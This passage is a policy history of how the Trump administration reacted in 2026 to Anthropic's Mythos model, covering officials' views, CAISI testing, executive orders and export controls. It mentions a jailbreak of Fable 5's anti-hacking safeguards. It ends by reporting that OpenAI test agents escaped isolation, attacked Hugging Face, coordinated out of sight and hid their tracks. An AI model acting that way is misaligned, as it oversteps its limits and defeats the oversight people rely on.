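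Both sides kept the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic out of the discussion. Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and mentioned a balance between innovation and safety. Anthropic listed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety as shared priorities, in that order. One official told Axios that the company was using its "Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", but conceded that it was working.

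### Nine officials on the scale

Four of the nine officials below are not known to have dismissed or ignored the risks of AI before Mythos, so they can't count as converts. Two others had already called some form of AI misuse a real danger.

| Official | Before Mythos | Highest step supported by public words afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | No known dismissal | Misuse in spring, loss of control by September | Became active, but not a convert |
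| Susie Wiles | No known dismissal | Silence | Became active, but not a convert |
| Sean Cairncross | No known dismissal | No words on record in these accounts | Did his job |
| JD Vance | Dismissal in Paris, worry about hacking in Rome | Misuse, with mild concern about loss of control in September | Partial shift |
| Michael Kratsios | Silence | Misuse | Small shift |
| Howard Lutnick | Misuse | No new statement | Acted, without a known change of view |
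| Pete Hegseth | Silence | Silence | None |
| Emil Michael | No known dismissal | No new statement | None |
| David Sacks | Ridicule | Misuse | Partial shift |

### Bessent

Treasury Secretary Bessent did more than anyone else in the cabinet to move the administration away from leaving AI companies alone. In a television interview that spring, he described "a step change in the power of one large language model" and said that other companies would soon match it. He thought Americans should be concerned about hackers using AI to break into their bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. In June, he told the Economic Club of New York that he thought about AI every day and called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

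Bessent's alarm was clearly triggered by the threat Mythos posed to the global financial system. Fortune (2026) reported that this threat was largely why he was leading the response to the model, which agrees with Mueller's account of the banks' warnings. As treasury secretary he was responsible for that system, so he had reason to fear a model that could break into networks whether or not he accepted any theory of superintelligence. By May he was privately alarmed at how slowly his colleagues were moving. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), which draws on four officials and other people who knew of the dispute, reported that he thought Cairncross in particular was taking too long to protect infrastructure and the banks.

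In September, he expressed a wider worry in a CNBC interview, which Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ* relayed in Greek. He listed the most important AI risks on which America and China might agree, starting with uncontrolled AI agents, followed by hackers and makers of biological weapons who don't work for any state. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that when he described American talks with China in May, he spoke of keeping such non-state actors from exploiting powerful models. He seems to have added uncontrolled agents to his list over the summer, more likely because of an incident in July than because of Mythos. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

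Bessent's stated concern moved from misuse of AI to loss of control over it. He is not known to have said that AI could end humanity.

### Wiles and Cairncross

Wiles's views are harder to determine. In her best-known statement on the subject, a post on X in early May, she wrote that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy, to drive safe deployment of powerful technologies". The post doesn't name any danger, so she counts as publicly silent on the risks.

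Unnamed colleagues describe her as more worried. She and Bessent met almost daily for several months with other officials troubled by the lack of safeguards, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. The meetings began after Sacks persuaded Trump in May to drop a planned order on AI. This is good evidence that she wanted more oversight, but weaker evidence about why, because a chief of staff also has reason to object when an adviser overturns months of work with one phone call to the president.

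Cairncross's job required him to worry about hacking. The White House put him in charge of its response to Mythos, and his attempts to control who could use the model annoyed colleagues who wanted a say, according to Ramkumar et al. Bessent found him too slow, while others found him too controlling. By September he and Bessent were both pressing for stronger protections, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. These accounts rely on other people's descriptions of Cairncross and do not quote him on the danger.

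### Vance

Among the president's senior officials, Vance has the best claim to a documented shift, though it was narrower than the press suggested. In Paris he had dismissed safety worries. On the April call he warned the company heads that new models could help attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to defend. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to people familiar with the call.

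Bessent worried about the centre of the financial system, while Vance worried about victims in places like the small Ohio towns he has often written and spoken about. Large banks have security teams and were getting early access to Mythos. A rural water company may have just one person looking after its computers, who may also look after the pumps.

The Straits Times reported that some officials, including Vance, then suggested using the Defense Production Act to make AI companies disclose information and work with the security agencies. Biden had based his reporting order on the same law. The suggestion shows that Vance was prepared to go well beyond friendly phone calls, though it was only an idea and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

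But he had already imagined "a world where there is no cybersecurity" in his Rome interview of May 2025, so the April briefing probably didn't introduce him to the danger. It led him to act on a worry he had mentioned to a columnist.

That autumn, Vance rejected the idea that AI would destroy human life, saying he saw no evidence for it and thought the slow loss of privacy a much greater concern, according to *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), an account of a *New York Post* interview. The same week, he told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, which relayed a *Guardian* report, treated the remark as a sign that he took the risk more seriously than Trump did. It reads more like a challenge to executives who asked for regulation, telling them that they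 could solve the problem themselves if they believed what they were saying.

Vance came closest to concern about loss of control on 23 September. He said he got "a little worried" when companies announced that they could no longer control their tools, and that the remedy was to hold them accountable (Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace*, 2026). A week later he said a takeover by killer robots was "just not gonna happen", and called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*). In December he told students in Alabama that superintelligence "will be just fine" as long as people remembered to stay in control of the robots (quoted in The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*). The argument for existential risk is that staying in control may be technically difficult even for people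 who remember to try.

### Kratsios and Lutnick

Discussing Mythos in a May interview, Kratsios said that cyber risk "obviously is here now", and that the government had to be able to test for other dangers too, because future models might be very good at things related to biological or nuclear threats. But he also called Mythos an opportunity to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world" by finding and repairing flaws (transcript, Milken Institute, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*).

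That places him at concern about misuse, one step above his silence at the United Nations and in New Delhi. The change is small, because the action plan he signed in July 2025 already directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In May he was mostly saying in public what he had already signed. He still opposed a single law for AI and preferred to let existing agencies regulate its uses. In September Bloomberg's sources named him and Sacks as the leaders of the camp that thought regulation would stifle innovation.

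In a June 2025 announcement, Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later, his Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes. This may not have been a change of mind, since Lutnick had already named cybersecurity as a "demonstrable" risk in the 2025 announcement, and he isn't known to have explained the new policy as one.

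Ambition explains his conduct at least as well as a changed view of the danger does. He had played a lesser part in writing Trump's June order on AI security, and Bloomberg's sources described the export controls as an effort to stake his claim on AI policy. In May, thezvi had noted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should supervise the most powerful models.

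### Hegseth and Michael

Hegseth did not change course, and the Pentagon kept calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while the White House looked for ways around the label. By 29 April officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies bring in the company's new models, including Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One official said every agency except Hegseth's wanted to use Anthropic. A person quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) attributed this to other departments not wanting to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

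The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer. The department's leaders could find the model useful and still treat its maker as a threat, because their dispute was about who decides how the armed forces use AI. Mythos's capabilities didn't settle that dispute, and they may have made Hegseth keener to win it, since control over a more capable model is more valuable.

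Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made no known statement after the announcement that shows he changed course. Neither his case nor Hegseth's is evidence that Mythos frightened anyone.

### Sacks and the case that defenders can cope

Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar in March but kept advising Trump as co-chair of a technology council. When he discussed Mythos on the *All-In* podcast in April, he said that whenever Anthropic scared people, one had to ask whether it was "part of their Chicken Little routine". But this time he told listeners to "take this seriously" and judged the warning to be "more on the real side".

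Unlike most officials, he also gave a reason. A model that is better at writing code is better at finding mistakes in code. Some of those mistakes are security flaws, and a model that can find several may be able to combine them into an attack. He could accept this reasoning without believing anything about machines having goals of their own. Five months earlier he had called the people giving warnings a "Doomer Industrial Complex", so his own statements show a move from ridicule to concern about misuse.

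On a podcast soon afterwards, he said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but he didn't think it was one "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do". He meant that companies and agencies should use the same AI tools to strengthen their own security.

This is a serious argument. A network's owner can search for flaws from inside, while a criminal has to search from outside, and once someone repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it. Anthropic relied on the same reasoning when it gave Mythos to defenders first. UK AISI's test doesn't contradict him, because it included no defenders. Vance later made a similar case, saying that good defence was the best weapon against attacks.

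That condition is hard to meet because, once a flaw is found, someone must write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine without breaking anything else. Many hospitals and water companies run old equipment that they can't easily update. Sacks's argument therefore works well for JPMorgan Chase, but much less well for the places Vance had named on the April call. It also depends on defenders getting the tools first, which becomes harder to arrange once similar models are free to download.

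Repairing software also doesn't answer the argument for existential risk. It may slow down an AI system that is trying to escape control, but it doesn't address why the system is trying. Sacks's remark is poor evidence of what he thought about extinction, because he used the word "existential" to talk about hacking. He accepted that this danger was real, but his policy position didn't change to match. He then helped defeat the order that other officials had written to deal with it, and in September he was still arguing that existing liability laws gave companies enough reason to be careful.

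### Was it a "doomer moment"?

Officials who had scorned Biden's plans for reviewing new models were drawing up something similar, so Platformer's columnist was right that the administration had changed direction. The federal agencies were afraid that someone would use Mythos to break into a bank. The columnist confused this with a fear of human extinction when he wrote that a growing number of agencies now belonged to the "doomer industrial complex", Sacks's phrase for people who warn of extinction.

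Goldman (2026) wrote at the time, in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, that the new push for evaluations had less to do with existential dangers than with immediate threats to national security. The strongest quotation against this reading came from Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who told Fox Business that AI models should be "proven safe" before release, like a new drug. But he was also talking about models that might "create vulnerabilities". Goldman perhaps overstated the contrast with Biden, whose advisers also worried mainly about misuse.

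thezvi read the same events differently, and wrote that the administration was being dragged "kicking and screaming" into admitting that catastrophic risks were real. That is fair if "catastrophic" includes a collapse of the payment system. Such a collapse could ruin millions of people, but they would still be alive and in charge of what happened next.

Some of the confusion came from secondhand reports. The Daily Beast began its summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s September report with fears for "humanity's future". The opening of the *Journal*'s own text, which Mint carried as *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, describes Bessent's worry that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the banking system. Officials also had reasons to act that were unrelated to either danger. GZERO Media pointed out that voters were turning against AI because of jobs and data centres' electricity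 use, with congressional elections due in November.

One report does suggest that some officials had a deeper fear of losing control of AI. In September a senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times, for *‘It’s going to be fine’*, that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned about an unchecked intelligence explosion, a term for the runaway self-improvement that Obama's science council described in 2016.

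The claim deserves some weight. People at the leading companies were talking to Bessent regularly, so a senior person there could well have known what worried him. About ten days later, Bessent publicly named uncontrolled agents as a major risk. The source also called most of the rest of the administration "accelerationist", meaning that it wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Someone trying to make the government look converted is unlikely to have said that.

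Still, this is one anonymous person's summary of other people's views, with no quotation from Bessent or Cairncross. Companies that wanted Washington to act had a reason to describe a powerful ally as more worried than he was. An official could also be the "most concerned" without being very concerned, if his colleagues were barely concerned at all. Bloomberg's sources, who discussed the same two officials that week, spoke of cyber experts and Wall Street. The report is from September, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies, so it can't show what anyone feared in April.

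Bessent was important enough by then that his name came up for the job of AI czar (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'*). In an Axios interview on 3 October, he criticised "alarmism without solutions" from parts of the AI community (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He still wanted safe development and more cooperation with China (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). But he put the responsibility on the laboratories, and when the interviewer mentioned executives asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

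## May to July 2026: model testing, a shelved order and export controls

Between May and July 2026, the Trump administration signed testing agreements with three more AI developers, dropped and then revived an executive order on AI, and used export law against Anthropic, which took a commercial model offline for 18 days. Officials justified these measures by citing the danger of hacking or of foreign armies obtaining American models. They didn't present any of the measures as protection against loss of control or extinction.

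### The CAISI agreements of 5 May

On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI examine new models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may also assess models after release and do research with the companies. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because refusals would otherwise hide what a model could do for someone who got round them. CAISI can run tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By 5 May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

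The announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks" without listing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told CAISI in 2025 to focus on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, so those are the most likely subjects.

If CAISI finds something alarming, it can do little more than tell the developer and colleagues in other agencies. NIST expects the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release, so a developer could read CAISI's objections and release the model anyway.

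MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities. Five developers were now participating. The testing provisions in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked in January 2025, worked differently.

| | Biden's reporting duty (revoked) | CAISI agreements of May 2026 |
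|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Companies covered | Any company above a computing threshold | Those that sign |
| Who tests the model | The company, which reports its results | Government staff |
| When | From the planning of a training run onwards | Before and after release |
| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, deception of human overseers, self-replication | National security risks, not listed |
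| Protection of model weights | Company must report its measures | Not mentioned |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Government staff had already been testing models under the 2024 agreements, which Trump never cancelled. Trump abolished the compulsory half of Biden's policy in 2025 and expanded the voluntary half in 2026, so Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, overstated the change when she told Goldman that the administration had made a 180-degree turn. The compulsory half was the only one that could bind developers who didn't want to cooperate. It was also the half that named deception and self-replication, the two dangers on the list most directly related to loss of control.

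CAISI was small for this work, and its leadership was unsettled. In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered this too little compared with similar institutes abroad. At the end of April the administration dismissed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after a few days in the job. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment. Chris Fall, who had worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him.

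The Commerce Department removed the details from its website within a week of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Deleting the page did not by itself end the agreements, and none of the three companies is known to have withdrawn. But officials were then arguing over who should test AI models, and the press release favored Commerce by giving it the job.

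### What officials were drafting

The *New York Times* reported on 4 May that the White House was considering an executive order creating a working group of officials and technology executives to design a system of oversight. One proposal was a formal government review of new models. The newspaper cited US officials and people briefed on the talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* relayed that some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but no power to stop their release. A White House official called talk of possible orders "speculation".

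Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), which summarised the same *Times* report, said that the plan was "modeled after Britain's approach" and that officials would check whether new releases met safety standards. UK AISI can't block a release, so the option of first access without a veto was much closer to the British system than a formal review would have been. CAISI was already doing something very similar to the first-access option.

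At the same time, the White House's cyber office was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to test AI models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026), a weaker source, mentions a possible second order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI. If that proposal existed, it had more to do with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic than with testing.

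The president's advisers also contradicted each other in public. After Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs that need approval, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, posted that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a position between theirs, saying the administration would let companies keep innovating, "but our charge in the U.S. government is maintaining safety", according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

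Agencies also fought over who would do the testing. Commerce wanted to keep CAISI in charge, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable case, because CAISI's experts don't necessarily have the access to classified threat information or the knowledge of advanced hacking that parts of the security establishment have.

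By the third week of May there was a single seven-page draft, which Politico obtained and published on 22 May (Cai, 2026, *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*). It no longer included the working group or the formal review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that most of the text dealt with the government's own computers. The draft also directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for new models. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency (NSA) would define through secret tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with selected outside partners, who would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

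### The calls that stopped the order

Trump was due to sign the draft on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies, and some executives were already in the air when officials called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters. He said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

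David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, is most often credited with changing the president's mind, and the evidence for this is good. POLITICO's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* cites a senior White House official and two other people familiar with the matter, and other newspapers reached the same conclusion from their own sources. Three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had indicated he could accept it. Late on Wednesday night he began raising objections, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to the *Washington Post* and POLITICO reports summarised in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls*.

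Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Their role is harder to judge because the reports give much less detail about what they told him, and their companies didn't respond to Axios. Both companies were developing advanced models that the scheme might have covered.

Trump may not have needed much persuading to delay the order. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that the president "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted". The Decoder attributes the second remark to a government official, but Axios identified the speaker only as a source familiar with the discussions. That description of the order was wrong, because the people who wrote it were worried about hackers and nothing in the draft dealt with extinction.

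Sacks argued that a voluntary review would work in practice like a licence, because companies would feel obliged to wait for it, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The first argument is stronger than the draft's defenders allowed. A senior White House official told Politico that the scheme was voluntary, but that every one of the companies had promised to follow it. Three months earlier, the government had told every agency to stop using Anthropic, so an AI company that refused a request all its competitors had accepted would be taking a considerable risk.

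The second argument is weaker because the draft stated that it authorized no compulsory licensing, and a later president who wanted licensing could look for authority in another law whether or not a voluntary scheme existed. Trump's commerce secretary looked for that authority in another law three weeks later.

A wait of up to 90 days was also a real drawback. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of technology, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, CAISI or the NSA would be examining about six models at any time if every review took the full 90 days, or about two if each took 30 days.

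### How well do we know who wanted what?

Politico described three camps inside the administration, and most later accounts repeat its description. That description rests mainly on two anonymous White House officials, so later articles that name the same three camps are usually not independent confirmation. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* brought the officials' remarks to a wider audience.

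Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and his under secretary Emil Michael supposedly wanted the tightest control. This is the least certain of the three attributions. One official called them "AI hawks" who feared that people would use the technology maliciously and wanted to keep it from China. The other said Hegseth thought the draft didn't go far enough. Neither man is known to have said so, and neither official described what rule the two would have preferred. Hegseth had also spent the winter trying to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, so he had a reason other than fear of AI to want more power over AI companies.

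Wiles and Bessent reportedly favoured the voluntary scheme in the draft. The evidence on Bessent is stronger because it matches his public statements and the separate account of Cai and colleagues, who spoke to other officials about his impatience. Wiles's position is less clear. The Daily Beast puts her on the fence but also quotes an official who considered her "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road", and her own post that month defended innovators against bureaucracy. Her work to revive the order shows that she wanted this scheme, but we can only guess how much further she would have gone.

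Sacks wanted the least government intervention, and his position is the best documented because he argued for it under his own name. Again according to one official, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was "caught in the middle", trying both to satisfy the industry and to protect the government's systems. That description fits his job.

These camps disagreed about control, and a person's camp doesn't show how much they feared AI. The supposed hawks worried about China and misuse. Sacks accepted that Mythos was dangerous but still opposed the remedy.

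People outside the administration wanted much more than any of the camps did. That week Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other supporters of the president signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The exact figures deserve some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules.

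### The order Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed a revised order in private twelve days after shelving the first. Wiles revived the order with Bessent and Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which cites two officials and other unnamed people. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the White House that it couldn't put off a decision forever because their models would only become more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night.

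The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which became Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. It also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber defence agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Vice President JD Vance had worried about such institutions on his April call with AI executives. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate how they found software flaws and distributed fixes.

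Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme for new models. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to be covered. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before it released the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The period would end when those partners got the model, and the public might wait longer, though press reports often described it as 30 days before public release.

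The NSA would measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived the people overseeing it, would fall outside the scheme unless it had advanced cyber capabilities too. Biden's revoked order had covered all three risks.

The revision changed very little else. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce was formally added to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won the battle of delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

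A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had achieved much more, including the voluntary framework and its restriction to advanced models. The article also reported that he and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. But the leaked May draft already made the framework voluntary, and Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted the licensing clause from it a week before Trump signed the order. Sacks may have won these points earlier in the spring. As far as the texts show, his telephone call on 21 May won the industry only 60 days.

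CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the shorter period as a sign that the people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible still dominated the White House. Cooksey's reading of the text is more accurate, though CSIS is right that the order required nothing of developers. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House denied it was overseeing AI models at all.

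Sacks praised the signed order on X, saying it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order doesn't go quite that far. One clause says that nothing in its section of the order authorizes compulsory licensing, but another preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so an official could still require licenses if a statute authorized it.

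### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic says it spent weeks beforehand testing those safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private firms. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Bessent was Amazon's point of contact, although he had no formal role in testing AI.

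At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

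The letter covered only foreign users. Anthropic said it couldn't separate them from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models, including Fable 5, for everyone that evening.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used both powers in an "is-informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it and doesn't need a published rule.

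This was a new use of the law, and the legal case for it had several weak points. The Commerce Department had consistently held that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export, because the software stays where it is. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took that view and were still on its website. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. Lutnick also used a rule about particular countries to restrict people from every country, so a Canadian accountant, for example, needed a licence because of concerns about the Russian army.

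The law firm acknowledged that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis, given how good these models reportedly were at hacking. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Anthropic also disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to the statement, this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, companies could hardly release any. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe,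 signed a letter supporting its position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The dispute also shows that voluntary testing gave a developer little protection. Anthropic had cooperated before the release, but the government still stopped the model three days later, acting on a tip from another company.

### How the suspension ended

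Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. Fable 5 stayed offline. In return Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which didn't elaborate.

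Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days by the count in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 from 1 July. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*). The president had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any requirement for government approval.

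Other companies appear to have taken note of the government's action against Mythos 5. On the day the model partly returned, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's report does not name the developer but quotes it as calling the arrangement a "short-term step". The company was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government take away a competitor's product.

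### Warnings of overcorrection and political abuse

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told Axios in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* that he feared the administration might overcorrect. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and asked policymakers not to act on "science fiction". He thought scaring workers and companies away from using AI was the greater danger. He suggested that some AI companies were invoking safety to win regulations that suited them, and urged officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives.

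Huang has a point about whom officials listen to, since a few large developers were helping to design the system that would test them. But he sells chips to most of those developers and had recently won permission to resume some sales to China, so he has a large financial interest in how quickly people adopt AI. His objection about science fiction mostly doesn't apply to the June order and the export letter, which dealt with hacking, a risk UK AISI had measured in its own tests.

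The suspension of Fable 5 is a better example of overcorrection than anything Huang mentioned. Investors complained that it gave Chinese developers, whose cheaper models were improving quickly, time to catch up. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the government cut off every user of the model to prevent something those users could do with a competitor's product.

Sacks had a different worry, that future administrations might abuse a testing scheme. Republicans had complained since 2024 that AI safety rules were a cover for censorship, and Lutnick repeated the complaint when he renamed CAISI. A testing body with a veto could make a company change its model's answers about politics before allowing the model to be sold. The 2026 measures left less room for this than a general power to judge safety would have. The June order covers hacking, where tests have fairly clear results, and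 doesn't mention the content of models' answers. But the NSA's threshold is secret, so an outsider couldn't check whether officials had applied it fairly.

Chowdhury thought the present administration might abuse such a power. She called evaluations "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Some evidence for this predated June. Kahn noted press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, an almost equally capable model, without the same scrutiny. In March, a federal judge had found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The president had already tried to drive Anthropic out of government before the company lost its product in June.

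The case for retaliation in June is still incomplete. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to want the company harmed. Amazon contacted Bessent, who had spent the spring repairing relations with Anthropic. Lutnick then lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if the aim was to punish the company. Haste explains the episode at least as well. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

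Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that was transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar argument on 26 May, when the order looked dead and Lutnick's letter was still 17 days away. They accepted that officials who could choose trusted partners could use that power to pick winners. But they thought that without a settled process the government would bargain with each company in private, and would overreach when a threat arrived.

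## September to December 2026: a sceptical president and a new oversight body

In the spring and early summer of 2026, Donald Trump's officials worried mainly about people misusing AI. By September, staff at the leading AI companies were publicly warning that AI systems might escape human control and kill everyone. Trump called the warnings a hoax. Within three weeks, he had agreed to a dialogue with China on AI, signed an accord with six technology companies and set up a task force on AI's risks and opportunities.

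### How the alarm spread

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that intruders had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and moved to contain them. It had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the agents were working towards a goal that people had set for the test, but they acted on their own once outside it and tried to cover their tracks.

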